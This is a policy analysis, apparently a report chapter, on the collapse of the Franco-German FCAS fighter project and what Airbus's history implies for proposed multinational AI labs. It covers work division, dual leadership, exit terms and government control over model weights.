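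Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS traces the failure to the original decision. *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026) quotes him as saying that the governments chose to divide responsibilities 50/50 under French leadership without considering whether this could work. They kept this formula in a political agreement in November 2022. A statement on the agreement, published by Bruxelles2 (2022), promised a balanced approach with France as project leader, which let Dassault emphasize French leadership while Airbus emphasized balance.

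The companies were due to start building prototypes in 2025, but neither submitted the required bid. RUSI reports that ministers failed to settle the dispute that summer and autumn, and that a joint statement promised by Christmas never appeared. Another attempt to settle it failed in April 2026.

### What Dassault and Airbus each wanted

Dassault wanted clear authority over the fighter. Airbus represented two of the three countries, and Dassault complained that this gave Airbus two-thirds of the work and left Dassault, the supposed leader, with one-third. It asked for 51 per cent of the prototype phase. *Quoi de neuf Outre-Rhin ?* (2026), a press review by the German foundation KAS, says that Dassault based its claim to lead on its expertise. Dassault had designed complete fighters on its own, while German industry had not done so since 1945. Maulny agreed that Dassault deserved a larger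 share of the fighter.

Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted "interdependency", with the companies sharing technology, management and work in a way that reflected Airbus's role in both Germany and Spain. Tran reports that Dassault had made clear it wanted Airbus as a subcontractor. Under that arrangement, Germany and Spain would have helped pay for an aircraft without learning how to design the next one.

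The companies also disagreed about who should choose the suppliers. Suppose the fighter needs a flight-control computer, and Dassault prefers the French firm that supplied the Rafale. Dassault could argue that it must be free to choose because it is responsible for the aircraft's safety, cost and schedule. If the three countries decided together, Airbus would represent two of them. But if Dassault decided alone, it would probably favour firms it already knew, and German and Spanish suppliers would lose orders and experience. Both arguments are reasonable, and the civil Airbus partners had also had to choose between awarding work by competence and by national quota.

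Know-how was harder to divide because a company cannot take it back after sharing it. Dassault had built up its knowledge over decades, and a partner that acquired it could later use it in a competing aircraft. Airbus and the German government had to consider that an air force keeps a fighter for about forty years. Without access to the design, Germany might need Dassault's help for every major repair or upgrade in that time. The dispute covered the companies' existing knowledge as well as what they would develop together. RUSI notes that political leaders had to intervene in 2022 before the companies could agree on access to each other's existing intellectual property.

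Both companies also had alternatives. Dassault was working on an upgraded Rafale, due in 2032, and its head, Eric Trappier, said in March 2026 that a new fighter would cost less than €50 billion. German firms had begun coordinating their own work in November 2025 in case FCAS failed. The companies needed an agreement less than the governments did, and the governments could not easily impose one. Macron was politically weak and had little influence over Dassault. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's coalition included the CSU, the governing party of Bavaria, where much of Germany's military aircraft industry is located.

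### What the governments ended in June 2026

Merz and Macron discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro on 5 June, and the decision to drop it became public three days later. German officials said Merz had advised Macron not to pursue the joint fighter further, according to Rinke and Hepher in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. Macron's office said the German authorities had decided that "it was not possible to put further pressure on the companies". A German official told AFP that the two leaders had reached a "shared assessment" (*France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*). Most likely, Merz decided to end the project and Macron accepted. French officials thought political leaders should give industry clear direction, according to TWZ's *Franco-German Future Fighter Effort Collapses Over Irreconcilable Differences*.

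The governments ended the joint fighter but not all of FCAS. Merz called the combat cloud "the real core of FCAS" in a speech at the Berlin air show on 10 June, according to The Irish Times' *Germany plots next steps after European fighter jet project collapses* (2026). The German Federal Government's summary, *Strengthening Europe as a continent for aviation*, says that cooperation would now focus on this network. Airbus, Thales and the Spanish firm Indra are to continue the work, Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* reports. Keeping the name FCAS was partly a way for Macron to save face. That spring, RUSI had doubted that joint work on an engine, drones and software would last without a common aircraft.

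Großwald also reports that Dassault will develop France's next fighter alone. Renaud Bellais of the Fondation Jean Jaurès, a French think tank, called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for Dassault because France lacks the money to fund the development by itself. Germany has a growing defence budget but too little experience of designing fighters.

A general breakdown in relations cannot explain why the fighter failed, because the two governments still work closely on defence. In July the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed to intensify cooperation in six areas, and the countries have set up a joint steering group on nuclear matters.

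### Whether Airbus will join the British-Italian-Japanese fighter

Germany still needs a successor to the Eurofighter. The day after Merz's speech, according to Janes, Airbus announced Team Gen 6, a group of 13 German and Spanish companies, to continue the fighter work. The main alternative is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter together. In October, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz a part in it.

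Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said on 28 October that the company could join GCAP (Euronews, *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*, 2026). His head of defence, Michael Schoellhorn, was less keen. He told Handelsblatt that Airbus would not just make "the fin or a wing", and that an aircraft with a 60-tonne take-off weight would be more of a bomber (*Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium*, 2026). The same article cites a Financial Times report of planned meetings between Airbus and BAE Systems. The meetings may cover drones and the combat cloud as well as the fighter, because the GCAP companies have already done much of the work on the aircraft.

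The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027. He says that Germany can either join GCAP or have Airbus lead a project with other European partners, and that German industry cannot manage a fighter alone (*Pistorius*, 2026). *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026) reports that Italy supports full German membership of GCAP, with observer status as a first step. The works council at Airbus's Manching site in Bavaria opposes joining and wants a national project that foreign partners could enter later. Volker Mayer-Lay, a member of parliament from Merz's party, prefers working with Spain and Sweden.

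Germany could easily end up in the same quarrel if it joined GCAP. RUSI expects German industry to demand an equal share and a strong say over the design, which would mean reopening what the three GCAP countries have already agreed. A partnership with Sweden might instead be lopsided, and so unstable, because Germany's economy is far larger, the analyst Sash Tusa told Tran.

### How the fighter differed from civil Airbus

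The fighter project differed from civil Airbus in at least four ways that could explain why it failed.

| | Civil Airbus | The FCAS fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Separate firms with a jointly owned consortium until 2001, then one company | Dassault and Airbus, with no joint company |
| Customers | Airlines around the world | The governments paying for development |
| Know-how | Each firm specialised in its own sections | Both companies wanted to keep or gain the ability to design a whole fighter |
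| Requirements | One aircraft could suit airlines in many countries | France wanted a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither |

Maulny thinks Dassault and Airbus might have developed common interests if they had created a joint company to manage the fighter. But he also thinks Dassault would have refused and Airbus would have considered taking Dassault over. If he is right, the lack of a joint company may have helped cause the project's failure, but it was also a result of the two companies' rivalry.

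Civil Airbus also built successful airliners for thirty years before its staff had a single employer, and the A380's problems came after the merger. But the consortium's members shared a profit or loss, and they had managers such as Roger Béteille who worked for the aircraft as a whole. On the fighter, disputes the companies could not settle went to ministers, and eventually to the French president and the German chancellor.

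**Commercial customers.** Airlines could refuse to buy an Airbus, and a lost order hurt every partner, which gave the partners a reason to settle their fights over work. The fighter had no such customers. Its buyers were the same governments that were trying to protect their national firms, and these governments cared far more than an airline would have about which partner designed the wing. The companies also would not have delivered any aircraft before about 2040.

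Know-how is harder to keep secret between partners on a stealthy fighter than it was on the A300. Hawker Siddeley could build the A300's wings without teaching its partners how, because they mainly needed to know how the wings would connect to the fuselage. A stealthy fighter's shape affects how visible it is to radar, how it flies and where the engine and weapons can go, so its designers need to know more about each other's work. Dassault and Airbus also had reason to guard their know-how because they already competed for export orders, Dassault with the Rafale and Airbus as one of the makers of the Eurofighter.

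**Military needs.** A carrier aircraft has to survive hard landings and stay within size and weight limits. Germany would have had to accept these limits without benefiting from them. But the French, German and Spanish defence chiefs had signed a common statement of requirements by 2019, and Tran writes that France had wanted both capabilities from the outset. Germany therefore knew about the difference when it joined, and may have minded it more once the companies had fallen out. One design can also serve both purposes, since the Rafale comes in land and carrier versions.

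Any of these differences could have contributed, and the most plausible explanation combines several. Rivalry over know-how made the companies unwilling to compromise, and they had no shared business to make compromise worthwhile. Different military needs then gave the German government less reason to keep pushing them to agree. But civil Airbus and the fighter differ on all four points, so comparing them cannot show which mattered most, or whether a common company alone would have saved the fighter.

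France and Germany also needed each other less for the fighter than for Airbus. In 1969 neither was willing to finance the A300 alone. In 2026 France had a company that could design a fighter and Germany had the money to look for another partner, so both could more easily imagine leaving.

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter with separate national firms, valuable military secrets and governments as customers, so those conditions do not always prevent a joint fighter. France left that project in the 1980s, when it wanted a carrier aircraft and leadership of the design, as it did again in the Franco-German project. This suggests that one or both of those demands make France a difficult partner on fighters, but because France made them together both times, the two cases cannot separate their effects.

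## Proposals to build AI jointly on the Airbus model

France and Germany remained interested in shared technology projects after their joint fighter failed. Nine days after the decision to drop the fighter became public in June 2026, Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported a joint appeal at a Paris technology fair. Several writers had already named Airbus as the model for building AI together, mostly meaning the consortium of the 1970s. The two most detailed proposals give few rules for choosing leaders, limiting vetoes or letting a country leave.

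### From "AIbus" to a full proposal

In April 2024 Mateo Valero, who heads Barcelona's national supercomputing centre, and Crespo published an article in the Spanish newspaper El País headlined "Es la hora de 'AIbus'" ("It is time for 'AIbus'"). The rest of the headline was a call for Europe to create a large AI company. Tan and colleagues cite the article as one of several calls from directors of public labs for more coordinated government action.

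The comparison soon became familiar. The Fondation Concorde, a French think tank, proposed an "AI Airbus" in February 2025. In *The Concorde Foundation proposes an AI Airbus* (2025), Szczepanski complained that the think tank was struggling to think outside the box. That May, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argued for a European alternative to American AI in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025), published by Social Europe. She also wrote in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Airbus should be Europe's "blueprint for developing its own AI systems", according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Europe needs its own AI infrastructure* (2025).

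In August 2025 Coyle joined Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson and Robin Berjon in publishing *Airbus for AI*, which turned the slogan into a plan.

### The Public AI Company

The plan is for "middle powers", countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain that have good researchers but no leading AI company. Tan and colleagues argue that these countries are wasting money by working separately. ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent even in France. Public labs build models that few people use. Foreign companies can also buy successful start-ups, as the American chipmaker AMD did with Finland's Silo AI, which had benefited from public supercomputers.

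Tan and colleagues would combine these efforts in a Public AI Company, in three steps:

1. Each country chooses a national entity to represent it. This could be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public lab or a new partnership.
2. The entities form a joint enterprise. It handles pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model), shares computers and experts, and sells one product under one brand.
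3. Each entity adapts the models to its own language and culture, runs them in local data centres and deals with its own public and politicians.

The proposals compare some of the national entities to flag carriers. A Spanish AI company would own its version of a model, as Iberia owns its aircraft. But Iberia did not build aircraft or own part of Airbus, whereas a national entity could be an owner, supplier and customer of the joint company at once.

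The company would start with ten people from two labs, who could build a first product in three months using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. It would then grow to "four labs, not twenty". Tan and colleagues say this would not need high-level political approval, unlike Airbus, which began with an agreement between ministers. A pilot of this size could show that the engineers work well together, but it would reveal little about how governments would behave once they had billions at stake.

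To limit political interference, they propose that the company have no permanent national quotas and that its managers base decisions on what customers need. It would also have clear milestones and a plan for closing down if it missed them. They cite Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt, and Gaia-X, a troubled European cloud project, as warnings. But they also want to recognise "the political realities", and do not explain what a government would receive for its money in place of a quota. Roger Béteille, too, first divided the work on Airbus by competence, but quotas became more important later.

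Governments could support the company by buying shares, promising to use its models or giving it access to public data and computers. A country could also run its national entity as a public utility, with a regulator setting its profits as a percentage of its investment. If the entity owned €900 million of computers, and the regulator allowed a 6 per cent return and let it recover the cost over three years, it could charge €354 million in the first year, on top of its running costs. But it might not earn that much, because its users could switch to ChatGPT, whereas a water company's customers have no other supplier.

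### How 1960s aerospace compares with AI

Tan and colleagues include a comparison of the two industries. These are its main rows, slightly shortened:

| | Aerospace in the 1960s | Frontier AI in the 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Boeing dominant, McDonnell Douglas second | OpenAI dominant, Anthropic and Google behind |
| Barriers to entry | Capital, engineering, regulation | Computing power, talent, data |
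| Product | Durable physical goods | Online services with continuous updates |
| Customers | A few airlines and militaries | Businesses, governments, developers, consumers |
| Revenue | Large contracts | Subscriptions and payment by use |
| Product cycle | Decades | Months |
| Government support | High in Europe, moderate in the United States | High everywhere |

The first row oversimplifies both markets. It leaves out Lockheed, whose L-1011 competed with the first Airbus. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic and Google has also largely disappeared since 2025.

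The main argument for joint action is the cost of entry. Boeing's 747 cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop in the late 1960s, or $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money. Tan and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest AI training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A single model is therefore cheaper to develop than an airliner, but Airbus built the A300 for more than thirty years, while an AI company has to replace its best model within months to keep up.

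Another difference is that a new AI lab can download a capable open model and build on it, whereas a new aircraft manufacturer in 1965 could not copy a Boeing 707. Open models make it easier to start a lab, but they also make it harder for the lab to charge for what it produces.

One tool governments used to launch Airbus was first orders from their national airlines, which its founders could ask for. AI has hundreds of millions of users, so no small group of buyers could guarantee demand in the same way. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to help mainly by paying for computers, talent and basic models.

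### Why a company and not a research organisation

The main rival model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* supports this approach. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also supports it and proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way.

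Tan and colleagues accept that a research consortium would create public value and protect sovereignty, but do not think it would produce a competitive model. Public labs lack risk capital and people who can turn research into products, and are very cautious about legal questions such as copyright. Members of a consortium also compete for a fixed amount of funding, so they tend to end up with "20 separate research agendas". A company that needs sales would have to choose one product.

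The history of Airbus partly supports these proposals. Airbus recovered in the late 1970s by giving an American airline what it needed. But it was still a loose consortium at the time, so its recovery is evidence for paying attention to customers, not for any particular legal form. Tan and colleagues also weaken their case slightly when they write that the speed of AI requires an organisation that is "more research lab than traditional manufacturer".

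Whether a company is the better choice also depends on its members' goals. They probably need one to win customers from OpenAI, but commercial pressure could be a drawback if they mainly want safer AI.

### The November 2025 blueprint

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for much the same group of countries. They leave open whether it should be a company or a research body. They argue that the partnership could concentrate on safe and reliable AI because it would not have to pursue short-term profit or market share.

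The memo's 29 signatories include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had also commented on *Airbus for AI*. One of the memo's main tables is adapted from a table in that earlier proposal. The two documents are therefore not fully independent support for the same idea.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier AI must either rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers can restrict access or exploit the countries' data, or avoid those models and fall behind economically and militarily. They think open models don't reliably solve this problem, because licences can forbid military use and governments may stop companies from releasing the most powerful systems.

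They list Airbus as a precedent beside CERN, the ITER fusion project, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. These had very different structures, and the memo adds in a note that all of them would need significant changes to work at the speed of AI. It draws several features from the group as a whole:

- The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that enough talented people work in the same place.
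- Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and could receive access and licensing rights in proportion.
- Appointed leaders would run the partnership with "operational autonomy" under the oversight of member states.
- An agreement would protect the knowledge that members bring with them and set rules for sharing what they develop together.

The last point addresses a problem that badly damaged the Franco-German fighter project. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, which would make such an agreement hard to enforce.

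### Which Airbus the proposals copy

*Airbus for AI* mostly describes the consortium that existed until 2001. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, refer explicitly to the 1970s. The memo by Abecassis and colleagues combines independent managers with government oversight. This is closest to Airbus after 2013, when the states gave up their formal vetoes over strategy, though the memo does not copy any particular period.

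| | *Airbus for AI* | The November 2025 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Closest period of Airbus | The consortium, with a full merger as one option | The company after 2013 |
| Division of work | By comparative advantage, without permanent quotas | A few core facilities, with benefits that could follow contributions |
| Choice of leaders | No rule | Appointed leaders, but no rule on who appoints them |
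| State vetoes | No rule | Oversight by members, but no list of decisions they could block |
| Exit | A plan for closing the whole company, but none for one member leaving | No rule |

Some of these gaps are reasonable. Both documents are short and are meant to persuade governments to start talking, and Abecassis and colleagues say they do not want to pre-empt the founding members' decisions. Tan and colleagues call the choice of governance structure particularly challenging and think it will probably be "something bespoke".

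The lack of exit rules is harder to excuse, because Britain, a founding member of Airbus, left and then rejoined. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan and colleagues mention only that Britain joined France and Germany "later".

Tan and colleagues also want the proposed consortium to act with "the speed and coherence of a single lab" while each country keeps its own entity. The Airbus consortium could sell quickly but never managed to act as a single firm.

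Abecassis and colleagues do not say which countries would get the core facilities. There would be fewer sites than members, so some governments would have to pay for a lab in another country. France and Germany fought hard over Airbus work in Toulouse and Hamburg, where much less was at stake.

Neither proposal mentions dual leadership. Abecassis and colleagues do argue for shared control, on the grounds that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from others. The same differences could also stop them from agreeing on other decisions.

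### What governments launched in 2026

On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will set up a joint research lab. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The lab will combine public computing power with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is more than €1 billion and that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

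Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that EFAI will be a non-profit organisation. In this respect, the governments chose something closer to CERN than to the company Tan and colleagues wanted, although private partners have promised €800 million over five years.

The lab appears to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative* but said its success would depend on a clear mission, agile governance and leaders with both technical and political skill. It expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026, so if the lab is the same project, it started at least eight months late.

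Governments and companies are also pursuing AI projects that do not require a joint lab:

- Nineteen EU countries have started a programme of more than €10 billion for industrial AI, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*.
- Eight companies, including Mistral and Airbus itself, promised to work together on AI at the Paris summit where EFAI was launched, as Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported. Airbus and Mistral will use AI to help develop low-emission aircraft.
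- The Commission is preparing a fund that could invest in AI companies, Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports.
- Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha formed a transatlantic partnership in April, according to Fortune (2026).

The partnership between Cohere and Aleph Alpha is a partial counterexample to the argument in *Airbus for AI* that private companies are unlikely to coordinate unless governments step in or one of them expects a takeover. But two companies can reach an agreement much more easily than ten can.

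### Whether public money could be enough

The most common objection to a joint lab is that governments cannot match what private companies spend. Abecassis and colleagues largely accept this. They note that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that no bridge power could match OpenAI's Stargate project alone. They also estimate what it will cost to stay at the frontier:

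| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

They warn that these projections are uncertain. Each projection also covers a single project rather than a year's budget, and a leading lab may carry out several such projects in a year. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, which would pay for only a small part of one leading training run in 2027. Public computing time will add to this, but probably won't close the gap.

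Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership does not need to match American spending. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with less money, and the partnership could bet on new methods instead of scale. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes anyone born elsewhere, even if they have worked in California for years.

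Their plan assumed that five "gigafactories", very large EU computing centres, would be running by 2027. That date already looks optimistic. The EU opened its call for bids only in July 2026, although it now wants seven gigafactories, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a country that wants real independence has to compete using methods known to work, rather than bet on new ones, and that anything else is "sovereignty theatre". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice if they act together, though none alone can match the United States or China.

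Others question whether Europe needs a frontier lab. Caffarra's *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) rejects the claim that all economic value will depend on frontier models, and opposes relying on American labs. *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (geopolitique.eu, 2026) recommends that countries share open models because owning every part of the technology is neither practical nor desirable. If either is right, governments could get much of what they want without a company like Airbus.

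If frontier models matter as much as Abecassis and colleagues believe, delay is a more serious problem for a joint AI lab than it was for Airbus. The founders of Airbus took more than three years to get from their first agreement to a consortium, but the cost of developing an airliner changed little in that time. The cost of a leading training run is projected to rise almost fourteenfold in three years, based on the projections above.

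## What Airbus's arrangements would do in a jointly run AI lab

The published proposals for a joint AI lab leave open who would choose its leaders and what a departing country could take with it. Applying Airbus's arrangements to an imaginary lab helps show what rules on these two questions would have to achieve.

Suppose France and Germany each own half of a lab and pay half its costs. The lab has a site near Paris and another in Munich, each with half the researchers and half the computers. It builds one general-purpose model at a time and sells access to it under one name. Both governments also want to use the model in their ministries and armed forces.

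### Dividing the work

Building a model takes four main stages. Staff first collect and filter data, mostly text and computer code. In pre-training, the model learns from this data by predicting it. In post-training, staff teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In evaluation, they test what it can do and whether it is safe. Tan and colleagues suggest that members of a joint lab could specialise in stages like these.

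Researchers have already divided the work this way. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 projects, describes OpenGPT-X, in which ten German organisations took part. The project had separate work packages for infrastructure, data filtering, training and evaluation. The work can therefore be split, although these partners all came from one country, so they had no national shares to protect.

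In the imaginary lab, a Paris team could handle data and pre-training, and a Munich team post-training and evaluation. Suppose the Paris team filters out documents about dangerous biology and accidentally removes a lot of ordinary medical text. Months later, the Munich team finds that the model gives poor medical answers and that post-training cannot easily supply knowledge the model never learned. The Paris team then has to extend or repeat pre-training. As with the A380's short cables, nobody notices the mistake until staff in the other country try to use the work.

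Some mistakes would be harder to notice than a cable that is too short. If the Paris team accidentally includes the Munich team's test questions in the training data, the model will score well on them whether or not it has learned the skill they test. Teams that shared their files would probably find the overlap, but national teams might miss it if they guarded their data as closely as the Airbus partners guarded their costs.

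AI researchers can test their work much earlier than aircraft builders can. An AI model made of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Paris could send Munich an unfinished version every week, whereas Toulouse had to wait for fuselage sections weighing up to 44 tonnes. Frequent tests would catch many mismatches within days. Airbus had a shared digital model of the A380, but it failed because Hamburg did not use it properly. Common tools would help the lab only if someone had the authority to make both sites use them.

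The stages of AI development also suit national quotas less well than aircraft sections do. A wing makes up roughly the same share of an aircraft throughout production, but the share of computing that goes to pre-training can change from one model to the next. If it fell from 70 per cent of the budget to 50, France would lose 20 percentage points of the work and probably demand something in return. British Aerospace needed only three points of compensation on the A320. The stages also follow one another, so Munich would often have to wait for Paris unless the two sites worked on different generations of the model.

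The sites could instead share each stage. Abecassis and colleagues cite work by GENCI, the French national computing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which computing centres train one model together while each keeps control of its own data. Both countries could then take part in pre-training. According to the memo, concentrated computing will probably remain slightly more effective, so sharing would have a drawback, as the second Airbus assembly line did.

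A division between the two countries might be useful at the evaluation stage, because each government would have a reason to test the other site's work thoroughly.

### Two leaders in a fast-moving field

Suppose the lab also has one French and one German chief executive, as EADS did until 2007, and the governments take nine months to agree on their successors, as the owners of EADS did in 2004 and 2005.

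AI would change a great deal in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models' "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, the time horizon would double 2.5 times in nine months (9 ÷ 3.6), making it about 5.7 times as long (2^2.5).

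The best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, or about three and a half working days. If the trend continued for nine months, they would reach about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The table applies the same calculation to other delays in Airbus's history.

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to end the shareholder pact, 2012 | 8 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
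| Choosing the second pair of chief executives, 2004 to 2005 | 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Freeze on payments within the consortium, 1974 to 1976 | More than 2 years | More than 6.7 | More than 100 times |

The last row is less reliable than the nine-month figure, because a trend this fast may not last two years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by a tenth, the growth over nine months would be between about 4.8 and 6.9 times. The time horizons themselves are less certain. The same reanalysis found that they could be 2.3 times too high or too low if there were a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take.

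Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon are also not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But this irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, far below the time horizons of today's models, so it gives little reason to dismiss a 5.7-fold increase now.

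The calculation measures how fast the field moves, not how far the lab would fall behind. Airbus's engineers kept preparing the A380 for its first flight during the succession dispute, and the lab's researchers could likewise keep training models that their leaders had already approved. On this view, a leadership dispute would embarrass the lab more than slow it down.

But the lab would need approval for new projects much more often than Airbus did. Airbus went years between launches of new airliners, while a leading AI lab may start several large projects in a year. The EADS board had to approve any investment above €200 million, and Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026. If the lab copied the EADS rule, every such run would need approval from a board divided between two countries. Nine months without clear leadership could therefore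 cause the lab to miss a whole generation of models.

It may also be good to require two people's agreement before releasing a model that might be dangerous, an argument for dual leadership that did not apply to airliners. The lab could require both chief executives to approve a release but let either one order a pause. EADS's rules made no such distinction, so a disagreement could delay a repair plan as easily as a new project.

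Either country could abuse the right to pause, much as Deutsche Airbus forced a production cut on its partners in 1977. The lab could limit the damage by ending each pause after a month unless independent evaluators supported continuing it. It could also avoid most succession disputes by fixing the next leader's nationality in advance, as the owners of EADS did in 2007, and by letting a deputy take over automatically if the governments missed the deadline for choosing a leader.

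### Leaving with a copy of the model

A partner that left the Airbus consortium would have kept its factories, but it could not have built a whole aircraft with them. BAE Systems had transferred its factories to Airbus by the time it left, so it used its put option to sell its stake for cash.

If Germany left the joint lab, it might keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both countries would then have the complete product.

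This makes a buyout harder to price. Suppose an independent expert values the lab at €10 billion, with €4 billion for the current model and the rest for the computers, staff and contracts. Germany's half is worth €5 billion. If Germany takes the money and keeps a copy of the model, France has paid the full price for a product that its former partner still owns. A fair price would depend on what Germany could do with its copy. France would lose little if German ministries used it, but a lot if Germany sold access to the lab's customers.

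The difference from Airbus may matter less than it first appears, because models go out of date quickly. At METR's rate, the time horizon of the best models grows about tenfold a year. Germany would have an ageing model and would still need researchers and computers to build the next one. It would be in a similar position to an aircraft firm that keeps its factory but loses its place in the next programme. An option like BAE's could then work reasonably well, with the price based mainly on the lab's computers and future projects.

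A copied model may remain dangerous after it loses its commercial value, because a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack can still do so when better models exist. Germany could also publish the weights, perhaps after a change of government. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on distribution work poorly for something people can copy.

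A technical lock might help. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding country a part, if this is technically feasible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, which would mean six of the nine likely founders the plan lists.

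With only two owners, a two-thirds requirement means that both must agree. If Germany left, neither country could use its copy of the model without the other, so either government could shut down the product by leaving. France and Germany tried to make withdrawal similarly difficult in their 1969 agreement on Airbus. A third keyholder, such as the Netherlands, would solve part of the problem, because France and the Netherlands could keep using the model without Germany.

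The lock would also have to work while the model was running, when its weights are normally unencrypted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that governments fund trials of chips with built-in protections, alongside safety tests and institutional oversight. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed approval. These controls would not stop Germany from running an unencrypted copy on ordinary chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume that a joint project would keep buying much of its advanced hardware from American companies, so France and Germany would also need those companies to cooperate.

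Two allies would probably do better to let a departing country keep every model finished before it left, but only for its own government's use, with no right to sell or publish them. Neither country could fully enforce these limits, but each would know in advance that its ministries could keep using those models if it left. That matters because governments would join such a lab largely to avoid depending on a supplier they do not control.

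### Reserved rights without a separate military part

France's security agreement with Airbus works because the company can keep its sensitive French assets in a separate subsidiary, so the state needs no similar rights over the factories that build airliners.

A general-purpose model has no separate military part comparable to Airbus's missile division. The same weights that help a hospital write software may help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends copying the satellite organisation, predicts that AGI will have mainly commercial uses. If so, a government that claimed security rights over the whole model would gain control over a mostly civilian business.

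The lab could still divide some of the work around the model between the two countries. French military staff could post-train a copy on classified data in a French data centre. France could own that version, approve the people who worked on it and veto its sale. Germany could do the same in Munich. The joint company would own only the general model, and the governments' rights would remain as narrow as they are at Airbus.

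But much of the military value might lie in the general model. Controlling the French military version would not be enough to stop a hostile country from using the general one. For that, France would need a say over who could buy access, which abilities the lab could sell and whether it could ever publish the weights. Those are also the lab's most important commercial decisions. Airbus's governments gave up their formal rights over strategy in 2013 and kept their rights over weapons, but those rights would be difficult to separate at an AI lab.

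A government that depends on a model it does not control can end up in a dispute with the company that makes it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came into conflict with the Pentagon, enforced its own usage policy and went to court. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that such a conflict does not arise when the government controls the model's weights. That may be true for one government, but if two shared control, the dispute would be between them instead. France might want to use the model to choose military targets, for example, while Germany wanted to forbid it.

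The same source reports that OpenAI reached a direct agreement with the American government that included explicit limits on use. The imaginary lab's owners would need a similar agreement with each other, but one that attached rights to decisions instead of assets. Forethought's draft treaty does this by requiring broad support for publishing weights, deploying a model or changing the basic values that the lab trains into it, and a simple majority for most other decisions.

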